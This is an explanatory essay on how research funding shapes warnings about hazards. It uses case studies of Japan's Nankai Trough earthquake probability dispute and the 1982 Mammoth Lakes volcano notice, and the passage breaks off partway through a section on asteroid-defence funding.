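# How Research Funding Affects Warnings About Hazards, and How to Weigh Claims From Scientists Who Seek Grants

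## How research money and public warnings are connected

Research funding and public warnings are connected because the people who know most about a hazard usually earn their living by studying it. A volcanologist who urges a town to prepare for an eruption may also be applying for money to put instruments on the volcano. A toxicologist who reports that a solvent is harmless may have done the work under contract to the firm that sells it. People outside the field must decide how much to believe, but they can seldom repeat the measurements. Consulting experts with no stake in the matter is of limited help, because most of them have never worked on the volcano or the solvent.

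Critics of industry say that companies pay for reassuring findings, while critics of academic science say that researchers raise alarm to attract funding. Both complaints assume that people tend to report what benefits them financially, so the same tests should apply to both. Those tests require a few clearly defined terms.

### Hazard, risk, conflict of interest and funding effect

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property, or social, economic or environmental disruption. Examples include earthquakes, viruses, toxic waste and dam failures. Risk is how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

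The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, bases its work on this difference. It evaluates whether chemicals and other exposures can cause cancer. In the preamble to these evaluations, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. In 2019 the agency replaced "risks" with "hazards" in the series title. It lists hazards even where the risk appears low, partly because nobody has documented how much exposure many populations get. A scientist can therefore describe a hazard accurately and still give listeners the wrong idea of the risk.

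A person has a conflict of interest when they gain or lose by what they report, whether or not this changes the report. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), written for medicine, defines it more fully as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is sound research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to students or colleagues. The volcanologist and the toxicologist therefore both have a conflict, even if neither has done anything wrong. The committee preferred to look at circumstances because outsiders can rarely establish motives, and trying to do so would be intrusive. It explained that most rules concentrate on money because money is easier to count, not because it corrupts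 more than ambition does.

The National Academies' *Do Sponsoring Organizations Influence Research?* (2023) records a workshop talk by Lisa Bero, who studies research bias at the University of Colorado. Bero called an emphasis on non-financial interests a red flag for industry involvement, and saw no evidence that being a vegetarian or practising yoga sways nutrition research more than financial conflicts do. Grants are hard to classify as either financial or non-financial interests. They are money, but little of it goes to the researcher personally, and much of their value to the winner is the career they support.

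A funding effect is a measured difference in results or conclusions between studies paid for by different kinds of funders. Sheldon Krimsky (2012), in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?*, traced the idea to the mid-1980s, when social scientists compared company-funded drug studies with those funded by nonprofits or governments and found that outcomes were correlated with the source of the money. Similar patterns turned up in research on tobacco and toxic chemicals. Krimsky warned against treating bias as the default explanation. For instance, a firm that pays for large trials only of drugs that did well in small ones will get more successes than a university that tests less promising drugs, even if neither cheats. The effect is also a pattern across many studies, holding "on a population scale", as Krimsky put it in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, so the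 sponsor's name alone cannot show that a particular study is wrong.

### Four ways of paying, and what each funder controls

A company that pays for a study of its own product is an interested sponsor, meaning that it gains from a particular answer. It may also control nearly everything that happens to the study. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the protocols and agreements of 42 clinical trials with industry involvement that Danish ethics committees had approved. A company was the main or only sponsor of 32 of them. The documents restricted the academic investigators' right to publish in 29 of those 32 trials, let the company stop the trial for any reason in 23, and gave it ownership of the data in 19. No trial's documents gave the investigators ownership,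 and in the other 13 trials it was unclear who owned the data.

The other ten trials had a non-commercial sponsor, with a company contributing only drugs, devices, staff or funds. Only one of the ten restricted publication. Industry money alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has control, and it helps to find out who ran the trial. The sample is small, and the proportions may have changed since the approvals in 2012 and 2013.

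Under a competitive public grant the funder has far less say once the work begins. The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) reserves the procurement contract for cases where the government is mainly buying something for its own use. A grant supports a public purpose, and the agency expects no "substantial involvement" in the work. (Where it does expect to be involved, it uses a cooperative agreement.)

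Funders exercise power mostly by choosing who gets the money. Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller who had served on several review panels, described the process in a 2011 post, *Reflections on funding panels*. Ten to twenty panellists meet for a few days, each proposal also gets up to five written reviews, and a programme manager then chooses which proposals to fund. Between 10 and 20 per cent succeed. A standard grant was $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The institution took a large share for overhead, and the winner could not use the grant to draw a bigger salary. Many scientists in university or government posts did not need grants to cover their salaries. But one researcher replied to the post that grants count for almost everything with university promotions committees.

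In the United States, political appointees are gaining control over research grants. Until recently, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reviewers who were mostly non-federal scientists assessed applications to the National Institutes of Health in two rounds before an institute director gave approval. At the National Science Foundation, career civil servants decided after taking outside advice. An executive order of August 2025, the White House's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, put senior appointees in charge of reviewing funding calls and discretionary grants, and made peer review advisory only. A rule that Vergano (2026) described in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research grants* would go further. It was still only a proposal in early December 2026, as McLean (2026) reported in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific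 research, experts say*. Congress had blocked it until 11 December, according to *Oppose OMB's Political Attacks on Scientific Research* (2026), a 5 Calls campaign page against the rule. An appointee with the final say on grants could deny money to research on a politically unwelcome hazard as easily as direct it to research on a favoured one.

Government agencies with a fixed mission, such as a geological survey that monitors volcanoes, pay staff to keep answering the same question. The agency controls the question, the timetable, and often the official wording of the answer. Its salaried scientists do not need volcanoes to look more dangerous this year than last, though the agency does need people to think volcanoes are worth monitoring.

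IARC is one such body that has written its own safeguards. Its mission sets the question of whether an agent can cause cancer in humans, and groups of outside experts meet for about eight days to answer it. Experts with a conflict of interest may attend as "Invited Specialists", who contribute to the discussion but don't draft the sections on cancer data or take part in the evaluation. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes all participants' declared interests, including income, research support and public statements. The programme makes no recommendations about regulation or further research, although its volumes point out gaps in knowledge.

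IARC mostly picks voting members who have published on the agents under review, and their reputations may be at stake in the result. The agency says that, in its decades of experience, the overwhelming majority have been committed to judging the evidence objectively. Since the agency is vouching for its own experts, a sceptic may reasonably want an outside check.

A philanthropy devoted to one cause has usually decided that the danger is serious before it makes its first grant. It picks the field, and if the field is small, it may pay most of the people in it. It can move quickly because a few staff and some outside advisers make the decisions, and it can fund an odd idea that would fail in a grant panel, where several people must all rate a proposal highly. This freedom also lets one donor's beliefs shape who enters the field. The funder may never ask to see a draft, but if everyone it hires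 already shared its worry, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The question, the finding and the presentation

Money can affect which questions researchers study, what they find, and how they present it. Bero and colleagues divide the process into the research agenda, the methods, the conduct of the study, and its publication. Here, "what they find" includes the effects of faulty methods, departures from the protocol, and withheld results, because each changes the evidence that reaches readers.

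Funding can affect which hazards scientists study. Suppose a country has one volcano above its capital and another above a fishing port, and the science ministry offers grants for protecting large cities. Ten years later, there are forty papers on the first volcano and two on the second. All of them may be correct, but someone who counts papers will still get a badly distorted idea of where the danger lies. Real sponsors have done something similar on purpose. Bero described a research centre, paid for by five tobacco companies, whose peer-reviewed projects covered subjects such as carpet fumes and the benefits of office plants, but not secondhand smoke.

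Funding can affect what a study finds. A manufacturer might commission a test of whether its solvent damages the liver. If the laboratory runs the test for ninety days, but this sort of damage takes a year to appear, it can report no effect without falsifying anything. That result is no evidence that the solvent is safe for the liver. A laboratory with a public grant could make the opposite error by checking a dozen organs and reporting only the one that looked bad.

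Funding can affect how a finding is presented. For example, engineers might calculate that a dam has a 2 per cent chance of failing in the next fifty years and give that figure in their paper. Their press release, issued a month before their grant comes up for renewal, might warn of catastrophic collapse within our lifetimes, while the dam's owner might cite the same paper and call the dam 98 per cent safe.

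The three problems need different remedies. Anyone can quickly correct the press release by reading the engineers' paper. A reader needs some knowledge of toxicology, or a second laboratory's results, to spot the problem with the ninety-day test. The neglect of the volcano is even harder to detect, because the papers that would reveal it do not exist.

### Two familiar positions

Many people believe that scientists issue warnings to raise money. Science or Not's *The alarmism accusation*, a web page by an opponent of that view, describes the argument as follows. Scientists who are short of funds manufacture a crisis around their own subject. The senior scientists who started the crisis control the grants, so their juniors propose only work that fits. Dissenters lose their funding and cannot get papers published, and the alarming position becomes the consensus because nobody funds any other.

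The climate scientist Judith Curry has defended a version of this argument that requires much less bad faith. Curry (2014) wrote in *More scientific mavericks needed* that peer review of grants and papers "torques research in a particular direction", so that work that might challenge the orthodoxy on dangerous climate change is not funded or even proposed. In a later post, *Science: in the doghouse(?)* (2015), Curry accepted that fabricated data do not seem to be a problem in climate science, but saw ample scope for scientists to use data and statistics selectively, with grants, media attention and policy influence among the rewards.

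Schmidt's post gives the usual reply, that a grant pays scientists to look into a question and nobody wins one for promising a particular answer. In Schmidt's experience, no panel member had even hinted at an applicant's politics. Applicants often exaggerated, usually about how important their idea was and seldom about how dramatic its implications were, and panels tended to react badly. Science or Not adds that a corrupt consensus would require very large numbers of people to behave deviously, and that evidence of this should be easy to find.

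These are mostly reports of personal experience, and they conflict. Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, who had once depended entirely on grants, replied to Schmidt's post that she recalled constantly searching for buzzwords and policy relevance. Schmidt answered that such things play almost no role in science funding. A commenter called Balazs, who had also sat on panels, then said that many proposals about water on the land surface ended with a "bogus" exercise using climate-model output, which applicants added to satisfy the demand for relevance.

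Both sides can be partly right, because they are often talking about different things. Schmidt's remark is about findings, while Curry's 2014 complaint was largely about which questions get asked, and Balazs's was about presentation. Schmidt's remark also considers one grant at a time, but most researchers will need another. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued in *Seven Costs of the Money Chase* (2017) that a strong record of positive results can be virtually necessary for continued funding. If so, the answer to one question could affect funding for the next. Lilienfeld was writing about his own field, psychology, and gave no measurements. The accusers tend to assume that alarm wins more money than reassurance, but that depends on who is paying.

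A careful judge of a warning would first examine the evidence, apart from the language used to present it, and only then ask which conclusion would have benefited the scientists and their funder. The judge would next look at how much similar funding has shifted results where someone has measured the effect. That measurement should determine how much to discount the warning, rather than the judge's reaction to learning who paid, which can be much stronger or weaker than the evidence supports. The judge would examine rival experts and their incentives in the same way, and give their agreement more weight when they did not all rely on the same data or funder. The judge would then check how earlier warnings from the same source or field turned out. There may be no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, in which case the judge would have to rely more on the earlier steps.

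## Separating the evidence from the way it is presented: Japan's Nankai Trough earthquake forecast

In January 2025 a Japanese government panel estimated the chance of a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough within 30 years at about 80 per cent. The trough is a trench about 700 kilometres long in the sea floor off Japan's Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Most of the time the plates stick together and strain builds up. Every century or two they slip, causing an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more. The most recent of these earthquakes were in 1944 and 1946.

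The official probability was 60 to 70 per cent in 2013 and 70 to 80 per cent in 2018, according to Xinhua's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025). It rose because the panel's method added about one percentage point for each year without an earthquake.

The 80 per cent figure depended on measurements of a harbour, a model that used them to estimate the date of the next earthquake, a decision to prefer that model to another, and a decision about what to print in a summary. The argument over the summary involved money. Outsiders can trace these steps because the panel publishes its calculations and a journalist obtained the minutes of its meetings.

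### From a harbour to a date

The panel is the Earthquake Research Committee, part of the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. For the Nankai Trough it used the "time-predictable model", which Kunihiko Shimazaki and Takashi Nakata proposed in 1980. The model assumes that strain builds up at a steady rate and that the fault slips whenever the strain reaches a fixed limit. The more the fault slips, the more strain it releases, and the longer it takes to reach the limit again. Forecasters can therefore use the size of the last earthquake to estimate roughly when the next one will happen, but not how large it will be.

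To use the model, the committee needed to know how far the fault had slipped in the past. It relied on uplift at Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku where the land rises suddenly in each great earthquake and sinks slowly in between. The geophysicist Manabu Hashimoto's *Is it valid to apply time predictable model to the evaluation* (2020) gives the uplifts that Shimazaki and Nakata used as 1.8 metres in 1707, 1.2 metres in 1854 and 1.15 metres in 1946.

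The Earthquake Research Committee's *Long-Term Evaluation of Earthquakes along the Nankai Trough*, second edition (2013), sets out the rest of the calculation. The 1854 earthquake raised the port by 1.2 metres, and the next one came 92 years later. Dividing the uplift by the wait gives a rate of about 13 millimetres a year. At that rate, the 1.15 metres of uplift in 1946 implies a wait of 88.2 years, which puts the next earthquake in about 2034. The 1707 earthquake offers a rough check, since its 1.8 metres of uplift implies a wait of 138 years and the actual wait was 147.

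### The same formula with a different average

For other earthquakes in the seas around Japan, the committee has no harbour records of this kind and uses a renewal model, which counts time from the last earthquake and otherwise considers only the lengths of past intervals. Great Nankai earthquakes struck in 1361, 1498, 1605, 1707, 1854 and 1946, at an average interval of 116.9 years. The committee left earlier ones out of its main calculation because the historical record before 1361 probably has gaps.

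Neither approach assumes that earthquakes keep exact time. In both, the committee spread the possible waiting times around the average with a curve called the Brownian passage time (BPT) distribution. It describes how long a steadily rising quantity, here strain, takes to reach a limit when random disturbances push it up and down along the way. If μ is the average interval and α measures how irregular the intervals are, the probability density for a wait of t years is

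f(t) = √(μ / (2πα²t³)) × exp(−(t − μ)² / (2μα²t)).

Adding up this curve from zero to t gives F(t), the share of intervals that have ended by year t. The committee wanted the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 years, given that none had come so far:

P = [F(t + 30) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

The denominator excludes intervals that would already have ended. At the start of 2013, 67 years had passed since the last earthquake. With the time-predictable average of 88.2 years and an α of 0.20, about 10 of every 100 intervals end within 67 years and 72 end within 97 years. So 90 would still be running in 2013, and 62 of those would end in the next 30 years, which gives a probability of 69 per cent. The committee also tried an α of 0.24, a value taken from faults on land, because a handful of intervals can look more regular than they are.

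| Source of the average | μ (years) | α | F(67) | F(97) | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift at Murotsu | 88.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 69% |
| Uplift at Murotsu | 88.2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 64% |
| Past intervals only | 116.9 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 20% |

The committee rounded these results to "60 to 70 per cent" and "about 20 per cent". Nearly all of the gap comes from one input, the average wait of 88 or 117 years, which depends heavily on old measurements. One of the two documents that record the 1854 uplift gives it as three to four *shaku*, or 0.9 to 1.2 metres. If the uplift was 0.9 metres, the time-predictable method gives a wait of about 118 years, and the probability falls to roughly 20 per cent even with the same model.

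The lower figure also depended on the choice of which earthquakes to include. The 1605 earthquake produced a large tsunami but little shaking, and may have happened on a different part of the fault or somewhere else. Without it, the average interval between earthquakes rises to 146 years and the 30-year probability drops to about 10 per cent. Across the sets of earthquakes the committee tried in 2013, the estimates ranged from 6 to about 30 per cent.

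### How the lower figure left the summary

Keiichi Ozawa, a reporter for the Japanese newspaper Chunichi Shimbun, obtained minutes of meetings from 2012 and 2013 and described them in a 2019 series. The seismologists wanted the report's summary to include the lower figure. They objected that the time-predictable model lacked wide support and that the committee used it for no other earthquake. In December 2012 an education ministry official, Yasuhiro Yoshida, offered four options: print no probability, print only the 20 per cent, print both figures, or print both and mark one as more official. The disaster-prevention experts at the joint meeting rejected all four.

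In February 2013 officials returned with new options. One was to leave the low figure out of the summary, which they warned was the option the seismologists most wanted to avoid. Several members at first favoured printing both figures, and one suggested asking governments to prepare for the higher one. Then another member argued forcefully that securing a budget had to come first, and by Ozawa's reading this changed the direction of the discussion. One member feared confusion if the official figure suddenly dropped, and another predicted that the 20 per cent figure would become the headline. The chair, or someone acting as chair, closed the discussion in favour of leaving the low figure out.

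The minutes do not name the speakers, and Ozawa chose which remarks to quote, so it is hard to say how much the budget argument mattered compared with the fear of confusion. But someone made that argument openly in a remark he quotes, "First and foremost, we need to secure the budget." The Headquarters' briefing slides on the revised evaluation (2025) are better evidence than a journalist's reading that science did not settle the matter. In them, officials wrote that the 2013 edition had not ranked the two models scientifically. The committee had kept the time-predictable model because the first edition, in 2001, had used it.

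Money therefore influenced how the forecast was presented, but the evidence does not show that it influenced the findings. The model had been in official use for more than a decade, and both probabilities had already been calculated when the members argued over which to print. Specialists in earthquake preparedness wanted the less alarming figure left out, while the scientists who studied the earthquake, the group usually accused of exaggerating hazards to get funding, wanted it shown.

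Ozawa says the low figure disappeared completely from the summary. The number is missing, but the published summary still refers readers to chapter 4 for the probability without the time-predictable model. It also mentions that critics had found problems with that model and rates the forecast's reliability as unknown. A reader who followed the reference would have found the 20 per cent figure in a table on page 43. Few people read that far into a technical report, and the headline carried none of these cautions.

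After the omission, the committee updated the high figure every year but not the low one, which would have roughly doubled by 2025 as time passed. In April 2024 the official English page, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Probability of the Next Megathrust Earthquake Along the Nankai Trough*, still gave only the high figure, 70 to 80 per cent. The special model used for the Nankai earthquake also made its probability hard to compare with those of other earthquakes. Ozawa reports that before damaging earthquakes struck Kumamoto in 2016 and Hokkaido in 2018, local governments there had advertised their low earthquake risk relative to the Nankai region to attract businesses.

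### Objections to the model, and a defence of the high figure

Hashimoto's technical criticism begins with the measurements. The uplifts for 1707 and 1854 come from old records of the water depth in the port. The records omit the measurement method, the weather and the time of day, which matters because the tide changes the depth. The "after" measurement for 1707 dates from about 50 years after the earthquake. Hashimoto simulated random errors of 30 centimetres in the two older uplifts and 10 centimetres in the 1946 one. With these errors, the expected date of the next earthquake ranged from the 2020s to the 2050s.

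The port also seems to sink too slowly to fit the model. A tide gauge there has recorded about 7 millimetres a year since the 1970s, but the model requires 13. At that rate, the port would have lost only about 64 of its 120 centimetres of uplift between 1854 and 1946. The leftover uplift should have accumulated over many earthquakes, but Hashimoto sees no sign of it in the geological data. This weakens the physical reasoning behind the model but doesn't quite rule the model out, since the rate of sinking may have changed over the centuries.

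Hashimoto's *Is the Long-Term Probability of the Occurrence of Large Earthquakes* (2022) adds the mathematical objection that the committee combined two methods with conflicting assumptions. The BPT curve assumes that earthquakes are the same size, while the time-predictable model depends on their sizes differing. Hashimoto recommended using average intervals, as the committee did elsewhere.

The committee knew of much of this in 2013. Its technical chapter cited the mismatch in sinking rates, doubts about using one port to represent the whole trough, and a study of small repeating earthquakes that did not fit the model. It also cited evidence for the model, including a study that found it worked back to the year 684 if the 1605 earthquake was left out. The committee kept the model, reasoning that nothing had refuted it and that, unlike a plain average, it took account of the physics of strain.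 Those are reasonable grounds for calculating the higher figure but much weaker grounds for publishing it alone.

Hashimoto, Ozawa and the historical seismologist Yasuyuki Kano then examined papers of the Kubono family, whose members had managed the port. They concluded that the 1707 uplift could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4 metres. Nakata and Shimazaki, who proposed the original model, replied that the depth records, which officials had kept, were reliable. They argued that the surveyors would have used the construction office's measuring rod, rather than the land office's, and that the recorded number of labourers was too small for digging to have deepened the harbour much. They dismissed the 2.4-metre estimate as hearsay.

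Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano answered that no surviving document shows which rod the surveyors used. They added that one set of depths, which Nakata and Shimazaki dated to 1845, would mean that the harbour had stayed level or risen since 1759, although it should have sunk by tens of centimetres. Their *Reply to Nakata and Shimazaki's Comment* (2024) is the source for both sides' arguments. Nakata and Shimazaki had a model of their own to defend, and Ozawa had published a book attacking the forecast, but neither fact is evidence of which rod the surveyors used.

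Nakata and Shimazaki also worried that press coverage of the criticism could harm preparations for the earthquake. Their concern might be a reason to explain the dispute carefully, but it is not evidence of how far the port rose in 1707.

The better defence of the high figure is precautionary. When experts cannot tell which of two probabilities is right, and being unprepared could lead to a great many deaths, it may be sensible to plan for the higher one. Hashimoto partly accepted this in 2020, writing that it might be reasonable to give countermeasures priority because knowledge was limited and one past interval had lasted only about 90 years. He objected that the report hid how the committee had reached its decision, so that readers mistook a partly political choice for a purely scientific one. Planning for the higher figure does not require concealing the lower one, as the committee member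 who wanted to print both and prepare for the higher had recognised.

Even the lower estimate, a one-in-five chance within 30 years, is high for a disaster of this size, and Ozawa says he is not playing down the threat or opposing preparation. The government's worst-case estimate is 298,000 deaths and up to 292 trillion yen in economic damage, according to *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency.

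A headline that puts "80 per cent" beside "298,000 deaths" pairs the probability of one event with the consequences of a much rarer one, even if both numbers are correct. The 80 per cent was the chance of any earthquake of about magnitude 8 or above. The death toll is for the worst case, a magnitude 9 earthquake that breaks the entire area. The committee says such events are at least ten times rarer than ordinary great Nankai earthquakes, and it has found no firm trace of one in some 5,000 years of geological evidence.

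### Two figures side by side

On 26 September 2025 the Earthquake Research Committee replaced the 80 per cent figure with two ranges, "60 to 90 per cent or more" and "20 to 50 per cent". Its *Long-Term Evaluation of Earthquakes along the Nankai Trough*, second edition, partly revised (2025), accepts several of Hashimoto's points. It now treats the uplifts as uncertain, with best estimates of 1.83 metres for 1707 and 1.13 metres for 1854, each give or take about half a metre, and 1.02 metres for 1946, give or take 6 centimetres. It also gives equal weight to the competing readings of the old documents.

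It also removed the mathematical conflict by adopting a version of the BPT model in which the average wait grows in proportion to the last uplift. The STAR-E Project (2025), a Japanese research programme on earthquakes and data science, traces the revised forecast to earlier papers from 2002 and 2011.

The committee calculated the ranges using Bayesian estimation. It generated many combinations of average interval and irregularity that fit the data and its starting assumptions, then calculated a 30-year probability from each. Each published range covers 70 per cent of those results. The uplift model gave an average interval of 95.9 years and a mean probability of about 70 per cent. The interval-only model gave an average interval of 117.4 years and a mean probability of about 40 per cent. That probability was about 20 per cent in 2013, and it rose mainly because twelve more years had passed.

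So the mean result from the uplift model was lower than the old headline of 80 per cent, although "90 per cent or more" sounds higher. The phrase comes from a rounding rule under which the committee writes any result of 94.5 per cent or above as "about 90 per cent or more". Jiji Press's *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) put the range at 60 to "94.5 pct or higher", which makes a rounding threshold look like a precise measurement.

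The committee said it could not determine which of the two models was scientifically better. But it strongly recommended that public bodies tell residents the danger was in Rank III, the highest of its three classes, which starts at 26 per cent. Where they needed a number, it advised them to emphasise the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. An earlier draft from the Headquarters had only "recommended" using the rank.

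This is more open than the 2013 summary, because a reader can take the two estimates and ignore the advice about which to stress. But the rank hides the disagreement again. The interval-only range begins below the 26 per cent threshold, though its mean is above it, and the 20 per cent figure from 2013 would have fallen in the middle class on the same scale. The JST article warns against another simplification, merging the ranges into "20 to 90 per cent". The ranges rest on different assumptions, and the two 70 per cent ranges do not overlap.

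Discussion continued after the revision. In April 2026, the Seismological Society of Japan's monograph on Nankai Trough alerts and disaster prevention included an article by the seismologist Kenji Satake on the government's revised model and probabilities.

### Robert Geller and the promise of prediction

Both of the committee's models assume that great earthquakes recur with some regularity. Robert Geller, an American seismologist who taught at the University of Tokyo from 1984 to 2017, thinks this assumption is wrong. In *The 'Imminent' Nankai Trough Mega Quake* (2019), his slides for a talk to foreign correspondents, he called the imminent earthquake a myth. He said that objective tests had contradicted the idea of earthquake cycles, and that damaging earthquakes had struck mostly outside the zones rated most dangerous on official maps.

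Geller also says that the promise of practical results attracted money long before the dispute over Murotsu. In David Zierler's interview *Robert J. Geller* (2022), he said that some Japanese seismologists in the 1960s wanted funds for basic observation and oversold its use for prediction. In a research plan published in 1962, known as the "blueprint", they promised, in Geller's paraphrase, that ten years of full funding would give a good chance of learning whether earthquakes could be predicted. He noted that this was safe for the applicants, because they promised only a probable answer to a preliminary question and could blame any failure on a shortfall in funding. Geller said that they were careful and "didn't lie".

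In the mid-1970s, according to Geller, a junior researcher at the University of Tokyo said on television that a magnitude 8 earthquake could strike the next day in the Tokai district, at the eastern end of the trough. More senior academics made similar claims, based on the supposed regularity of past earthquakes. After a near-panic, a few scientists and politicians persuaded parliament to pass a law in 1978 that paid for a warning system. If monitoring showed suspicious signs, the prime minister could announce that the earthquake would come within three days. The announcement would close roads and schools, so a false alarm would have been expensive. Television showed officials rehearsing the announcement every 1 September, until the Kobe earthquake of 1995 struck without warning and embarrassed everyone involved.

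The 1978 law concerned short-term prediction, which specifies a time, place and size precisely enough to justify an alarm. The 80 per cent figure was a long-term forecast. Geller rejects both, but the failure to find reliable warning signs in the days before an earthquake is weak evidence about whether the time since the 1946 earthquake makes another more likely.

Geller's account of motives also deserves some skepticism. He moved to Japan in 1984, so he did not witness the decisions made there in the 1960s and 1970s, and he had campaigned against prediction for some thirty years. He does recall one relevant incident from his time at the California Institute of Technology, when he and a colleague, Seth Stein, told a professor that a grant application promised things it was very unlikely to deliver. The professor replied, "First, we have to get the money." Geller believes that such exaggeration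 is common in nearly every field and country, but this incident involved only one proposal.

His slides also show that a critic can make official wording stronger. In 2017 a government working group wrote that it was *konnan* (difficult) to forecast the time, place and size of a Nankai earthquake with high certainty. Geller's English version says that reliable prediction is "impossible". Japanese officials sometimes write "difficult" as a polite way of saying no, so Geller may have conveyed the intended meaning, but someone reading only the English would not know that he had chosen a stronger word.

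Even Geller expects great earthquakes in the trough, but he disputes that anyone can say one is due. In the interview, he used a made-up rate of one every 200 years to show how small the chance is on any given day. If earthquakes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years would still be about 14 per cent. The committee's own calculation for random timing gives about 20 per cent. Geller advises people in Japan to keep a week's supply of bottled water and bolt their bookshelves to the wall, which he says they should be doing anyway.

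## Working out which way the incentives push

Robert Geller's professor needed a grant and promised too much to get it. The seismologists on the Nankai committee also depended on public money, but according to the minutes, they asked to print the less alarming figure. Knowing that scientists need funds is therefore not enough to predict whether they will exaggerate or understate. Anyone judging a warning has to ask who would gain from that particular claim and who would lose.

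### A table of gains and losses

The researcher, the employer and the funder need separate rows because their interests can conflict. Each may also fare one way when people first believe the claim and another if it later turns out to be wrong.

| | If people believe the claim | If the claim later proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Does it bring grants, a post or attention? Does it bring hostility? | Will anyone remember who made it? |
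| Employer | Does it help the organisation's budget or standing? Whom does it anger? | Does the blame fall on the organisation or its staff? |
| Funder | Does it support the funder's product, policy or cause? | Does the funder pay for the mistake, or does the public? |

The claim has to be specific, because "this volcano may erupt soon" and "nobody knows what this volcano will do" would produce different tables of incentives. The second may be the better argument for buying instruments. Timing also matters, since a grant next spring can influence a scientist more than embarrassment that might come after retirement, if at all.

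### The volcano notice at Mammoth Lakes

Mammoth Lakes is a ski resort in eastern California, on the edge of a huge volcanic crater called Long Valley. In May 1980, a week after Mount St Helens erupted in Washington State, four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 shook the area. The valley floor began to rise and spread, and swarms of smaller earthquakes followed. Rising magma seemed the most logical explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth--at Least on Paper*. In 1982 the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) issued a volcano "notice", the lowest of its three warning levels.

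Here is the table for that notice, filled in for the Survey's Long Valley Observatory.

| | If people believe the warning | If no eruption follows |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory scientists | Gain instruments and attention; lose local goodwill; salaries stay the same | Ridicule, and less trust in the next warning |
| Geological Survey | Gains a stronger case for its monitoring budget; angers businesses and local politicians | A reputation for guessing |
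| Congress and the Interior Department | Gain credit for protecting the public; hear complaints from voters whose property loses value | Blame for the economic damage |

The entries about budgets and credit are guesses. The observatory's instrument networks began operating in mid-1982, just as the warning went out. A sceptic could point to that timing, but such networks take time to plan, and the earthquakes of 1980 were reason enough to start.

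There is better evidence for the losses. Residents learned of the danger from a newspaper headline just before Memorial Day weekend, according to a later Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982*. Tourism collapsed and dozens of businesses reportedly closed. Estate agents claimed that sales fell by as much as half, and some 2,000 people, about 40 per cent of the town, reportedly left over two years. These figures are partly hearsay, and four large earthquakes may have put off some visitors regardless of what the Survey said. Scientists found threatening messages in their cars, and restaurants and hotels put up signs reading "Geologists not welcome". An estate agent told David Hill, who ran the monitoring, that somebody would put a bomb in his car if he didn't watch what he said.

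The town doesn't appear in the table because it neither employed nor funded the scientists. The table should also have a row for groups like this, which can punish scientists without paying them. Gary Flynn, the mayor pro tem, said that he and others had telephoned and written letters to get "responsible statements from the USGS".

The Survey later replaced its three warning levels with two, eliminating the notice, and declared that an eruption posed no immediate threat to public safety. Headquarters in Virginia redesigned the system without consulting the scientists who studied the valley. One federal scientist, speaking anonymously, noted that the change came while merchants and construction companies were complaining about the notice. The Survey's director, Dallas Peck, acknowledged receiving many critical letters but said they "did not sway us". He explained that the old system came from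 the National Weather Service and suited hurricanes, which forecasters can see coming, better than eruptions. By then, there were also fewer earthquakes and the ground was moving less.

Those are sensible reasons, so the timing doesn't prove that the lobbying worked. But all of the lobbying pushed the Survey toward saying less, and Roy Bailey, a USGS geophysicist who had studied the valley for several years, said the geology "hasn't really changed". Meanwhile, the county and state had built a second road out of town in case an eruption blocked the main one. Flynn took credit for naming it the "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop", which avoided reminding people of the volcano.

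The Survey eventually wrote rules that protect its scientists from some of this pressure. *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera* (Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues, 2002) sets out four colour codes with thresholds chosen in advance, so a scientist who raises the alert can point to a rule. The observatory's scientist-in-charge makes the final decision after consulting other scientists. The town and the ski area helped prepare the plan, which should make quarrels less likely but also gave a role to those with the most to lose from a warning. The thresholds are only guidelines. Nobody has a record of the signs that preceded the area's earlier eruptions, so the plan gives no probabilities, and the scientist-in-charge still has to rely on judgment.

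### Astronomers, weapons scientists and asteroids

A warning that an asteroid might hit somewhere on Earth doesn't drive visitors away from any particular resort, so scientists who give such warnings have less to fear from local people. Mellor (2007), in *Colliding Worlds*, argued that a small group of astronomers and planetary scientists had actively promoted the idea that an impact could destroy civilisation. Despite concerns about weapons in space, they repeatedly met scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars". Mellor explains this less by money than by the way the astronomers described asteroids. They used stories in which technology saves the world, and those stories need a weapon at the end.

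Money was also at stake. In 1990 a congressional committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. The astronomers' detection study proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop* records that the deflection study met in January 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

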